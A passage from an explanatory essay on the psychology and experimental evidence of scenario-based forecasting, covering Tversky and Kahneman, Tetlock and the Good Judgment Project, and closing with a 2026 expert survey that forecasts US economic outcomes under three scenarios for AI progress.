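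A storyline can therefore show readers that a certain route to an outcome exists. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way of assessing probabilities, partly because some outcomes are easier to tell as a story than others. A plan's success makes a good story because it follows a series of likely steps, while its failure could happen in many ways, each unlikely, that no single story covers. By this reasoning, a storyline in which AI progress stays on trend would seem more likely than a slowdown, even if the two are equally probable, because the slowdown might come from chip shortages, nervous investors, regulation or many other causes.

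Judging a whole story at once tends to produce a probability that is too high, whereas Carlsmith's critics described how assigning a probability to every step and multiplying them tends to produce one that is too low. Neither the experiments nor the critics' arguments show how large these errors are in AI forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the conjunction fallacy, and they warn that the results do not show how common it is elsewhere.

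### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event may raise people's estimates of its probability even when the scenario adds no cause. Carroll (1978) tested this in two experiments reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

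Carroll also asked some participants to explain the event they had imagined, and their predictions did not differ from those of people who had only imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people construct causes for it. Carroll's result favours a simpler account, that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind (the *availability heuristic*). If so, a vivid picture of daily life with superhuman AI could raise a reader's expectations as much as a careful argument for how it would come about.

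Later experiments found that the effect also occurs for events in people's own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested, and that imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen it. But in the football experiment, the effect did not extend to every related judgment. An AI storyline might likewise lead a reader to expect a dramatic event, such as a laboratory takeover, without changing her forecast for a measured quantity, such as a benchmark score.

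Carroll's participants each imagined one outcome, as readers of a single storyline do. A set of scenarios can make the other outcomes vivid too, and if all are equally vivid, the distortions may partly cancel out. Equal vividness is hard to achieve when one scenario involves robots and espionage and another involves several years of modest software updates.

Asking people for more alternatives does not always help, because they also notice how hard it is to think of them. In one experiment, people who recalled six examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve. The second group found it hard to think of twelve and seem to have concluded that they could not be very assertive. Similarly, a forecaster who struggles to list twelve ways AI progress might stall could conclude that a stall is improbable, even though she would have taken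 the possibility seriously after listing three.

### Splitting an event into parts

The conjunction fallacy concerns stories in which several things happen together. Scenario-first forecasters also *unpack* outcomes by replacing a general description with a list of specific ways it could come true. For example, "death from natural causes" becomes "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause". The two phrases describe the same event, but people give the second a higher probability.

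The best-known explanation is Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They weigh the evidence, or *support*, that comes to mind for a description H against the support for its alternative A:

judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

A detailed description brings more evidence to mind than a general one, so unpacking H raises s(H), and unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of H.

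Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster finds fast, medium and slow AI progress equally well supported, with 2 units of support each. When she judges fast progress, she thinks of the alternative only as "not fast", so she considers only 3 of the 4 units that support medium and slow progress. She puts the probability of fast progress at 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. She judges the other two the same way, and her three probabilities add up to 120%. If she had thought of the alternative as "medium or slow", she would have considered all 4 units and answered 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. The theory thus predicts that a storyline makes its own outcome seem likelier by unpacking it, and that a balanced set of scenarios can correct this if the forecaster keeps the others in view while she judges each one.

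The forecaster's 40% for "fast" and 60% for "not fast" add up to 100%. Tversky and Koehler report that judgments about two alternatives generally total 100%, and that excess totals appear with three or more. They also found that the excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. The effect does not depend on the experimenter hinting that the listed item matters. When people estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of their own phone number, the estimates across the digits totalled more than 100%.

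Researchers have since found unpacking effects in many areas, but also exceptions. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which some totals were too high and others too low, and they cite earlier evidence of totals below 100% even for two alternatives. So a forecaster can't assume that unpacking always inflates a total, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

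A list of parts also directs attention away from whatever is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the diagrams that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They varied which branches people saw in a diagram for "a car fails to start". Removing the branch for fuel problems, for example, should shift its probability to the branch for "all other problems". But people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

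So adding a "none of these" row to a list of AI scenarios doesn't by itself correct for scenarios the list omits. Suppose a forecaster would give 15% to a collapse in AI investment if it were listed, and 5% to everything else not on the list. If the list omits the collapse, "none of these" should get 20%. A forecaster who doesn't notice the omission will leave that row close to 5% and divide the other 15% among the listed scenarios.

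People also judged a kind of fault to be more important when its branch of the fault tree was presented as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. An author who presents fast AI progress as three scenarios and slow progress as one could therefore shift readers toward expecting fast progress without arguing for it. Dividing slow progress instead could shift them the other way.

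### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Tetlock tried scenario exercises on some of the political experts in his long forecasting study and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He placed the experts on a scale between *hedgehogs*, who apply one big idea to everything, and *foxes*, who combine many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas. According to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, foxes were better forecasters and changed their minds more readily. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as much as Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

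Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. The probabilities they gave added up to 1.0, as they should. He then had them assign a probability to each of many sub-scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes.

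Discussing the book in *Mind Wide Open*, the economist Bryan Caplan adds that foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the worst affected. They could think of a plausible way for almost any sub-scenario to happen, whereas hedgehogs dismissed the odder ones. Caplan quotes Tetlock's explanation that, as the images become vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". A second exercise, on the future of the Japanese economy, also led experts to raise their probabilities for things that did not happen.

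Dividing each probability by their sum makes them add up to one, but it doesn't fully repair the forecast. Tetlock's experts had to adjust their probabilities to add up to one, but Collins reports that foxes tended not to return to their original answers, and that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. In an invented example, a fox starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After exploring many routes to a break-up, she still gives unity 80%, but the routes now add up to 129%. Dividing by the total of 209% leaves unity at 38% and a break-up at 62%. The chance of a break-up has about tripled because that outcome had more branches.

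The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the faulty totals, because a total of 209% is wrong whatever the outcome. The accuracy finding rests on a small number of related outcomes in two countries, and Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in the 1995 referendum. If they had approved it, experts who had raised their estimates for a break-up might have looked perceptive.

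Experts respond to imagined pasts in a similar way. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently. This habit protects them from far-fetched scenarios but also makes it hard for them to learn from plausible ones. A scenario exercise on AI might therefore do most harm to the open-minded specialists whose judgment was best to begin with, and barely change the views of those already fixed in their hope or skepticism about AI.

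### Considering the opposite

Scenario consultants promote their method as a cure for overconfidence, and some experimental evidence supports the idea behind it. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People stated more realistic confidence when they had to write down a reason their chosen answer might be wrong, but not when they had to write down a reason it might be right.

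Tetlock's experts needed something like this. Collins reports that few of them allowed, without prompting, for the chance that their view of the world was wrong. They almost always assumed their own interpretation was correct when they gave probabilities, so they were reporting the probability from a single row of the table as if it were the weighted average. Adding even one serious scenario in which the forecaster's view is wrong corrects this mistake.

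Koriat and his colleagues asked for one reason against a chosen answer, a much smaller task than the Canadian exercise, in which Tetlock asked for probabilities on a large number of branches. Both results are consistent with using a few contrasting scenarios and stopping before there are too many branches. However, no one in these experiments varied the number of scenarios to find out where the benefit ends.

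Changing a question's wording can also make judgments more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Two changes reduced the error, and combining them reduced it most.

| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
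|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with a separate estimate of men over 55 first | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, with the separate estimate first | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer used results of this kind to attack Tversky and Kahneman's research programme broadly. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, lists the main papers in the dispute, including Gigerenzer's *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). In Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments, the illusion weakened but did not disappear, and most of their attempts to correct it failed on the Linda problem. Even when they asked students whether they would bet on "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller" for a chance to win $10, 56% chose "feminist bank teller", which could not be the better bet.

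An AI forecaster can borrow both changes. She can't count past arrivals of AGI, but she can ask in how many of 100 possible futures a laboratory automates its research by 2030, and in how many of those futures a government takes control of it. The second number can't exceed the first. The weighted table in a scenario-first method also ensures this, because multiplying a scenario's weight by a conditional probability never produces a number larger than either. Someone who forms only an overall impression from a storyline may judge the two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

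The weights in the table can still be distorted, because the forecaster has to judge them after spending days with the scenarios. Tetlock could detect the distortion in his experts because he had asked them the simple question first. A forecaster who strictly follows a scenario-first method assigns no likelihood until the scenarios are finished, so she has no earlier answer to compare with the later one. She could fix this by writing down a rough overall probability before she begins. If her final figure is very different, she can look for the evidence that changed it, and if she finds only a more vivid story, she can return to her original estimate.

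## Experiments that tested scenario methods against other ways of forecasting

The biases described above would matter less if forecasters who used scenarios still did better than those who used other methods. Testing this requires randomly assigning people to different methods and scoring them on the same questions, which few researchers have done. The closest thing to a direct trial took place in IARPA's forecasting tournament, which produced the superforecasters.

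### The Good Judgment Project's training trial

Tetlock's team in the tournament, the Good Judgment Project, competed with four other university groups to forecast political and economic events and ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years.

In Year 1, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Three groups had no training, three had scenario training and three had probability training. Within each set of three, members of one group worked alone, members of another worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and members of the third worked in teams of up to 25. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before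 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. In total, 85 questions closed in time to count.

Each training module took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It warned them against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made about Canada. The probability module taught people to look for base rates, average the estimates of models, polls and expert panels, and extrapolate trends. It warned them against overconfidence, neglecting base rates and noticing only confirming evidence.

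Forecasters who took the scenario training module were more accurate than those who had no training (p < .001), and those who took the probability module were more accurate still (p = .026). If the two modules were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2.6% of the time. The table gives average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

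| Working arrangement | Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
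| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Team | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Team | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Team | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Probability training did at least as well as scenario training in every row. Averaged over the nine rows, probability training lowered the score by 0.046 and scenario training by 0.017. The benefit of scenario training averaged 0.04 in the first week and was very small after that. Listing possibilities may help most before much news has arrived, but the pattern could also be chance. These are raw averages, and people chose which questions to answer, so the researchers standardised the scores within each question before testing for significance.

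Teamwork often mattered more than training. In the last week of a question, untrained teams scored 0.22, while people with either kind of training who worked alone scored 0.29.

A later paper from the same project, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), found no difference between the two modules. It analysed 384 Year 1 forecasters who had each attempted more than 30 questions and seem to have worked alone. The untrained group scored 0.42 and both trained groups scored 0.38. The gain is modest, equivalent to always putting 56.4% instead of 54.2% on the right answer to a yes/no question.

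The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Chang and colleagues had only 113 people with scenario training and 119 with probability training. The 95% interval for the difference between the modules therefore reaches about half the benefit of training in either direction, so they could easily have missed a small advantage. The gap in the table also averages only 0.017 among people who worked alone, compared with 0.035 in the other two arrangements. Probability training looks slightly better, but the margin is uncertain.

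The project did not repeat the comparison. In Year 2 it dropped the separate scenario groups and moved their members into groups that received either probability training or no training. According to Chang and colleagues, it also combined the scenario and probability material in a single module. Trained forecasters were 12% more accurate than untrained ones that year, and 6% and 7% more accurate in the next two years. These figures don't show how much the scenario material contributed.

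One exercise in the Year 2 training used scenarios within a probability-first forecast. It asked whether the House of Saud would still rule Saudi Arabia on 1 March 2013. The forecaster started from the base rate for long-lived autocracies surviving another year, which the exercise put at about 90%. She then considered King Abdullah's illness. If he had a 25% chance of dying before the deadline, and the regime had a 20% chance of collapse if he died and a 10% chance if he lived, the overall chance of collapse was 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 12.5%. This lowered her forecast for the regime's survival from 90% to 87.5%. A scenario-first forecaster would have written the two branches before thinking about likelihoods, and would have had no base rate for judging how little the king's health changed the forecast.

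In Year 4, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts citing comparison classes, the source of base rates, had the best average score, 0.17. Forecasts citing "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", probably the principle closest to scenario thinking, averaged 0.40, and those with no box ticked averaged 0.37. This is weaker evidence than the randomized trial because forecasters may have used comparison classes on easier questions.

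Base rates can also mislead forecasters. One Year 1 question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. Such events occurred in roughly 20% of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started at 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored, and did worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. A scenario exercise might have drawn attention to fishing disputes, but it might equally have made other confrontations that never happened seem more likely. A single question can't show which effect is larger.

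The trial's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so it does not show whether scenarios help with events five or ten years away. It also provides little evidence about events without precedent, such as a laboratory building AGI. Chang and colleagues argue that base rates helped even with events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the euro, but countries have left currency unions before.

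The other limit is that the trial tested a 45-minute lesson about scenarios, which people were free to ignore afterwards. They did not have to write out assumptions, build conditional forecasts and vary them. The trial was therefore not a proper test of scenario planning, but the probability module was just as short, and Chang and colleagues describe the scenario module as very similar to training that intelligence agencies already used.

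### Scenarios and confidence

Most people are too sure of their forecasts, so a method that made them less sure would probably help. Scenario planners say their method does this, but experiments have produced conflicting results.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, describe two earlier studies with opposite results. In Schoemaker (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as market share for a strategic issue they had chosen, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), psychology undergraduates made 50-year forecasts of quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker's students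 knew their subjects better, or because his study had no control group. Without one, the students may have widened their ranges simply because they were asked the same question twice.

Evidence from business forecasting is mostly consistent with Kuhn and Sniezek's findings. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) cites a 1987 experiment in which Schnaars and Topol gave people past sales figures along with optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios. The scenarios increased people's confidence but not their accuracy.

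*Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, 2013) treated scenarios as advice from a forecaster to someone who must use the forecast. Participants received a series of past figures and a statistical model's prediction, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. They made forecasts individually, then agreed on them as a group. According to Goodwin and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that experiment, the scenarios again increased confidence. Participants who received both scenarios were in a similar position to an official who is given a trend line for AI capabilities and two stories about where it might lead.

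Phadnis and colleagues ran their own tests with people who make such decisions for a living, including company owners, transport executives and government planners. They held workshops at three US transport agencies that each had to choose freight infrastructure investments for the next 30 years. Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident she was. She then read one of up to four scenarios, spent the morning discussing it with others who had the same one, and answered again. In the afternoon she heard about the remaining scenarios and answered a third time.

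At a US ocean port, the experts judged 15 investments at the beginning and end of the day. They changed 69.5% of their judgments, but their average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814. At a state transport department, 55% of judgments changed, and the distribution of confidence did not change significantly. Some experts became more confident and others less, and these changes cancelled out, so measuring only average confidence would have missed the scenarios' effect.

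The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of employer. At the port, when experts changed their minds after the morning session about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. When the group had found the investment wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53%. Some of this link is to be expected, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. Still, an expert given a different scenario might have made a different recommendation, even though the questionnaire was about the real next 30 years and a randomly assigned scenario is no evidence about those.

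Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgments after reading one scenario, compared with 71% overall. Tetlock's hedgehogs showed a similar resistance, which means that scenarios have the least effect on the people whose overconfidence they are supposed to correct. Phadnis and colleagues point out that these experts may also have changed fewer judgments because some scenarios matched the future they already expected.

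### Framing, flexibility and the quality of decisions

Scenarios might improve decisions without improving forecasts. At the third agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts how the government should invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside funds and deciding later. After the experts worked through several scenarios, support for committing to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Support for the least flexible option may have stayed as high as it did because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that the experts wanted to start building whatever the future held.

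Whether this was an improvement depends on how uncertain the future was. A planner who stays flexible by keeping every option open may build too little. The agency gave up its control group so that every expert could contribute to its plans, which means the day of discussion, rather than the scenarios, may have caused the change.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) compared scenario planning with traditional strategy tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It tested the *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words, for example as lives saved or lives lost. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it had a better effect on decision quality than the traditional tools. This is probably the most favourable experimental result for scenarios. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that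 the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have worked hard on scenarios may feel that they decided well even if they did not.

In a study of actual companies, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. Phadnis and colleagues observe that this may be because stronger firms are more likely to take up scenario planning.

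### When a best case and a worst case made forecasts worse

Goodwin and colleagues gave 68 business students graphs of the past 20 weeks' sales for six phones and tablets. A computer had generated every series by adding random noise to a constant level of 125 units, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. Each student forecast the next week's sales, stated how likely actual sales were to fall within 5% of the forecast, and decided how many units of each product to make, with a limit of 750 across all six.

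One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, mildly worded for one group and strongly worded for the other. For one phone, the best case described good reviews and a favourable economy, and the worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales from production plan (units) |
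|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.88 | 665 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.27 | 628 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.37 | 643 |

The scenarios increased the average error by about 40%, which made the production plans worse. The best possible plan would have had expected sales of 696 units. A standard forecasting program, given the same 20 weeks, had an average error of 10.67.

The students seem to have used whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales. People who extrapolate from a graph tend to give too much weight to the last point, and scenarios made this worse. If the last week's sales were 10 units above average, forecasts rose by roughly 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them, when they should not have risen. A student who saw sales go up apparently found the good reviews convincing and discounted the supplier dispute. An AI forecaster could make the same mistake if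 she read one scenario of fast progress and one of slow progress in the week of an impressive model release.

The pairs of scenarios also failed to widen the range of outcomes the students expected. In every group, the students' stated confidence implied that sales had a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 units, but the true figure was 12.5 for three of the products and 25 for the other three. Yet the students who received scenarios rated their usefulness for constructing forecasts at 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5. This is a good reason to be careful with any study that relies on users' opinions of a scenario exercise.

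The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because sales were pure noise around a fixed level. The stories therefore contained no useful information, and any response to them was an error. In a real market, news of a supplier dispute would be useful. The students also received their scenarios ready-made, and Goodwin and colleagues cite evidence that people become less overconfident when they write their own. They suggest having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic cases, so that neither gets ignored.

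*Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, cites 2017 work by Önkal, Goodwin and Gönül on a "scenario-dilution effect", in which a second scenario can push forecasts too far in the opposite direction from the first. People therefore do not always discount the scenario that fits badly, and a planner can't assume that adding an opposing scenario will restore balance.

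### Checking the forecasts inside scenarios

In most of these experiments, people read scenarios and then made separate forecasts, but Wicke and colleagues looked for forecasts in the scenarios themselves. In December 2015 they asked 40 students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned all Syrian refugees from entering, and to write scenarios for the following six months. The students had learned a brainstorming technique used by intelligence analysts, in which participants write down every thought without censoring it and then sort the results.

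The Turkish government made the decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the forecasts. The students had written 135 scenarios, and the 40 written first contained 176 forecasts. The researchers compared these forecasts with news reports and other sources for January to June 2016. About 44% had come true.

That number is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group. Other students who just listed what they expected might have been right 30% of the time, or 60%. The forecasts also varied greatly in difficulty, and 78% of them were general rather than specific. One student wrote that the ban "might affect unemployment rate", which would be hard to get wrong. Such statements can't receive a Brier score because they have no probabilities, and "might" could mean anything from 5% to 80%. If the students meant about 44% by it on average, their forecasts would be close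 to perfectly calibrated.

Wicke and colleagues also rated the scenarios for completeness, plausibility, coherence and other qualities. More than half earned the top rating on each, and 98.5% were rated fully coherent. Fewer than half of the forecasts came true, so coherence evidently does not guarantee accuracy, but the researchers did not test whether better-rated scenarios contained better forecasts. Students who made more forecasts were neither more nor less accurate than those who made fewer.

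### The missing trial

Long-range experiments have not scored accuracy, and the experiments that scored accuracy looked less than about a year ahead for most questions.

| Experiment | How far ahead | Comparison group | Forecasts scored against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and colleagues | One week | Yes | Yes, for simulated sales |
| Mellers and colleagues | 102 days on average | Yes | Yes |
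| Wicke and colleagues | Six months | No | Yes, without probabilities |
| Phadnis and colleagues | 30 years | No | No |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 50 years | Yes | Not due until the 2040s |

None of these experiments tested the full scenario-first method, in which forecasters do sensitivity analysis before estimating any likelihoods. The scenario training in the Good Judgment Project came closest, since it covered assumptions, causal drivers and decision trees, but forecasters could apply these as they wished. None of the experiments involved forecasting the long-range development of a technology. There is therefore no experimental evidence on whether sensitivity analysis makes forecasts of AI in 2035 better or worse.

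A proper trial would give both groups the same questions and the same amount of time. The scenario-first group would work on assumptions and conditional forecasts, and the probability-first group on base rates, trends and pooling. Equal time matters because a scenario exercise can take days, and people who think about a question for days may do better by any method. A third group could start with a base rate and then build scenarios, as in the exercise on the House of Saud. Everyone would record a quick estimate at the start, so that the researchers could measure how much each procedure changed people's estimates and whether it made them more accurate.

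The trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the methods half as large as the one training made in Year 1. This assumes that individual scores vary as much as they did among Chang and colleagues' forecasters. Finding enough questions would be harder than finding enough people. The calculation also assumes that the forecasters' scores are independent, which they would not be if most of the questions depended on a single trend in AI, and recruiting more people would not fix that. The researchers would need questions about many technologies, including some whose outcomes are already known but unfamiliar to the forecasters. They would then have to argue that what worked for batteries or gene sequencing also works for AI.

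## Expert panels that forecast AI progress scenario by scenario

Nobody has run that trial, but one recent survey collected both kinds of forecast from the same people. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to predict US economic statistics directly and under each of three scenarios for AI progress, and to give each scenario's probability. Readers can therefore combine the conditional forecasts using the law of total probability and check whether the result matches the direct forecast. This tests the forecasts' consistency, but their accuracy can't be tested until the earliest outcomes come due around 2030.

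### Who took part

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They call the last two groups "AI experts". The survey also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

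A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the participants as "69 leading economists". The institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the survey with university and Federal Reserve economists. "Leading" is generous, since only two of the 69 came from the institute's list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and 37% had published in a top-five economics journal. Participants were also younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which made the growth forecasts a little more cautious and the employment forecasts more extreme. They could not correct for traits they had not recorded, such as having enough interest in AI to spend a working day on the questionnaire.

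### The three scenarios

Each scenario described what AI systems could do by the end of 2030.

| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person one day | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
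| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

A capability counted only if an AI system could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do, whether or not anyone used the system. Karger and colleagues told participants that progress could be fast in some fields and slow in others, and asked them to pick the scenario that matched best overall. Participants weighted each scenario by the probability that a panel of experts would judge it the closest to reality.

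For each economic outcome, participants then gave a best estimate overall and one under each scenario. For some outcomes they also gave 10th and 90th percentile estimates, both overall and in the rapid scenario. The researchers checked that each person's weights added up to one and that the scenario forecasts were compatible with the overall one. For example, someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% or 4% depending on the scenario can't consistently expect 5% overall. Participants with incompatible answers could revise them.

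Participants also made direct forecasts, and the researchers required them to reconcile these with their scenario-based forecasts, so this method is not purely scenario-first. It is closer to the Saudi Arabia exercise in the Good Judgment Project, in which forecasters used scenarios to adjust an estimate they already had.

### What the economists expected

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, with 45.0% on slow and 12.6% on rapid. The public gave rapid progress 18.1%. The economists disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave slow progress 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

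In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) of 3.5% for 2050, which the survey defines as the average over 2045–2049. The median superforecaster forecast 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. None of these medians was close to the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the economists' median forecasts as 2.0% for slow progress and 2.8% for moderate progress. For comparison, the US economy grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025.

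Karger and colleagues also asked about the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected it to be 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 55.0% if it was rapid. The researchers use this 4.2-point gap to estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. At today's population, the gap is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

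That step turns a conditional forecast into something like a causal one, a problem the researchers acknowledge. Worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so AI may not explain the whole gap. For policies, the researchers asked about causation directly, telling participants to estimate the effect of each of six proposals in isolation, regardless of the political conditions that might lead to its adoption. The median economist thought a programme to retrain displaced workers would raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by a full point if AI progress was rapid.

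When economists explained in writing why AI that outperforms people at most tasks would add so little to growth, they most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity figures. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

The survey's dates may also explain some of the caution. The scenarios end in 2030, but the forecasts run to 2050. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, it still has two decades to catch up, so an economist could reasonably include very capable AI in her 2050 forecast under the slow scenario. This would narrow the gap between her forecasts for the different scenarios, even if she believes powerful AI would have large effects.

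The median economist was also very uncertain about outcomes in the rapid scenario. The forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with a 10th percentile of 1.0% and a 90th percentile of 7.0%. For labor force participation, the same range was 45.5% to 61%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

### Putting the forecasts back together

Multiplying each growth forecast by its scenario's weight gives

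0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.8% + 0.140 × 3.5% = 2.59%

When the researchers asked economists directly about growth in the same years, the median answer was 2.5%. The same calculation works for other outcomes in 2050.

| Outcome in 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
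| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 5.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The two methods agree closely, except on productivity and unemployment. If the scenarios had swayed the economists toward dramatic outcomes, as they did Tetlock's experts on Canada, the weighted averages should have been much more dramatic than the direct forecasts. But the economists had only three scenarios and knew that their answers had to be compatible, whereas Tetlock's experts judged many sub-scenarios. The checks also produced some of the agreement, although Karger and colleagues report that the revisions changed the group forecasts very little.

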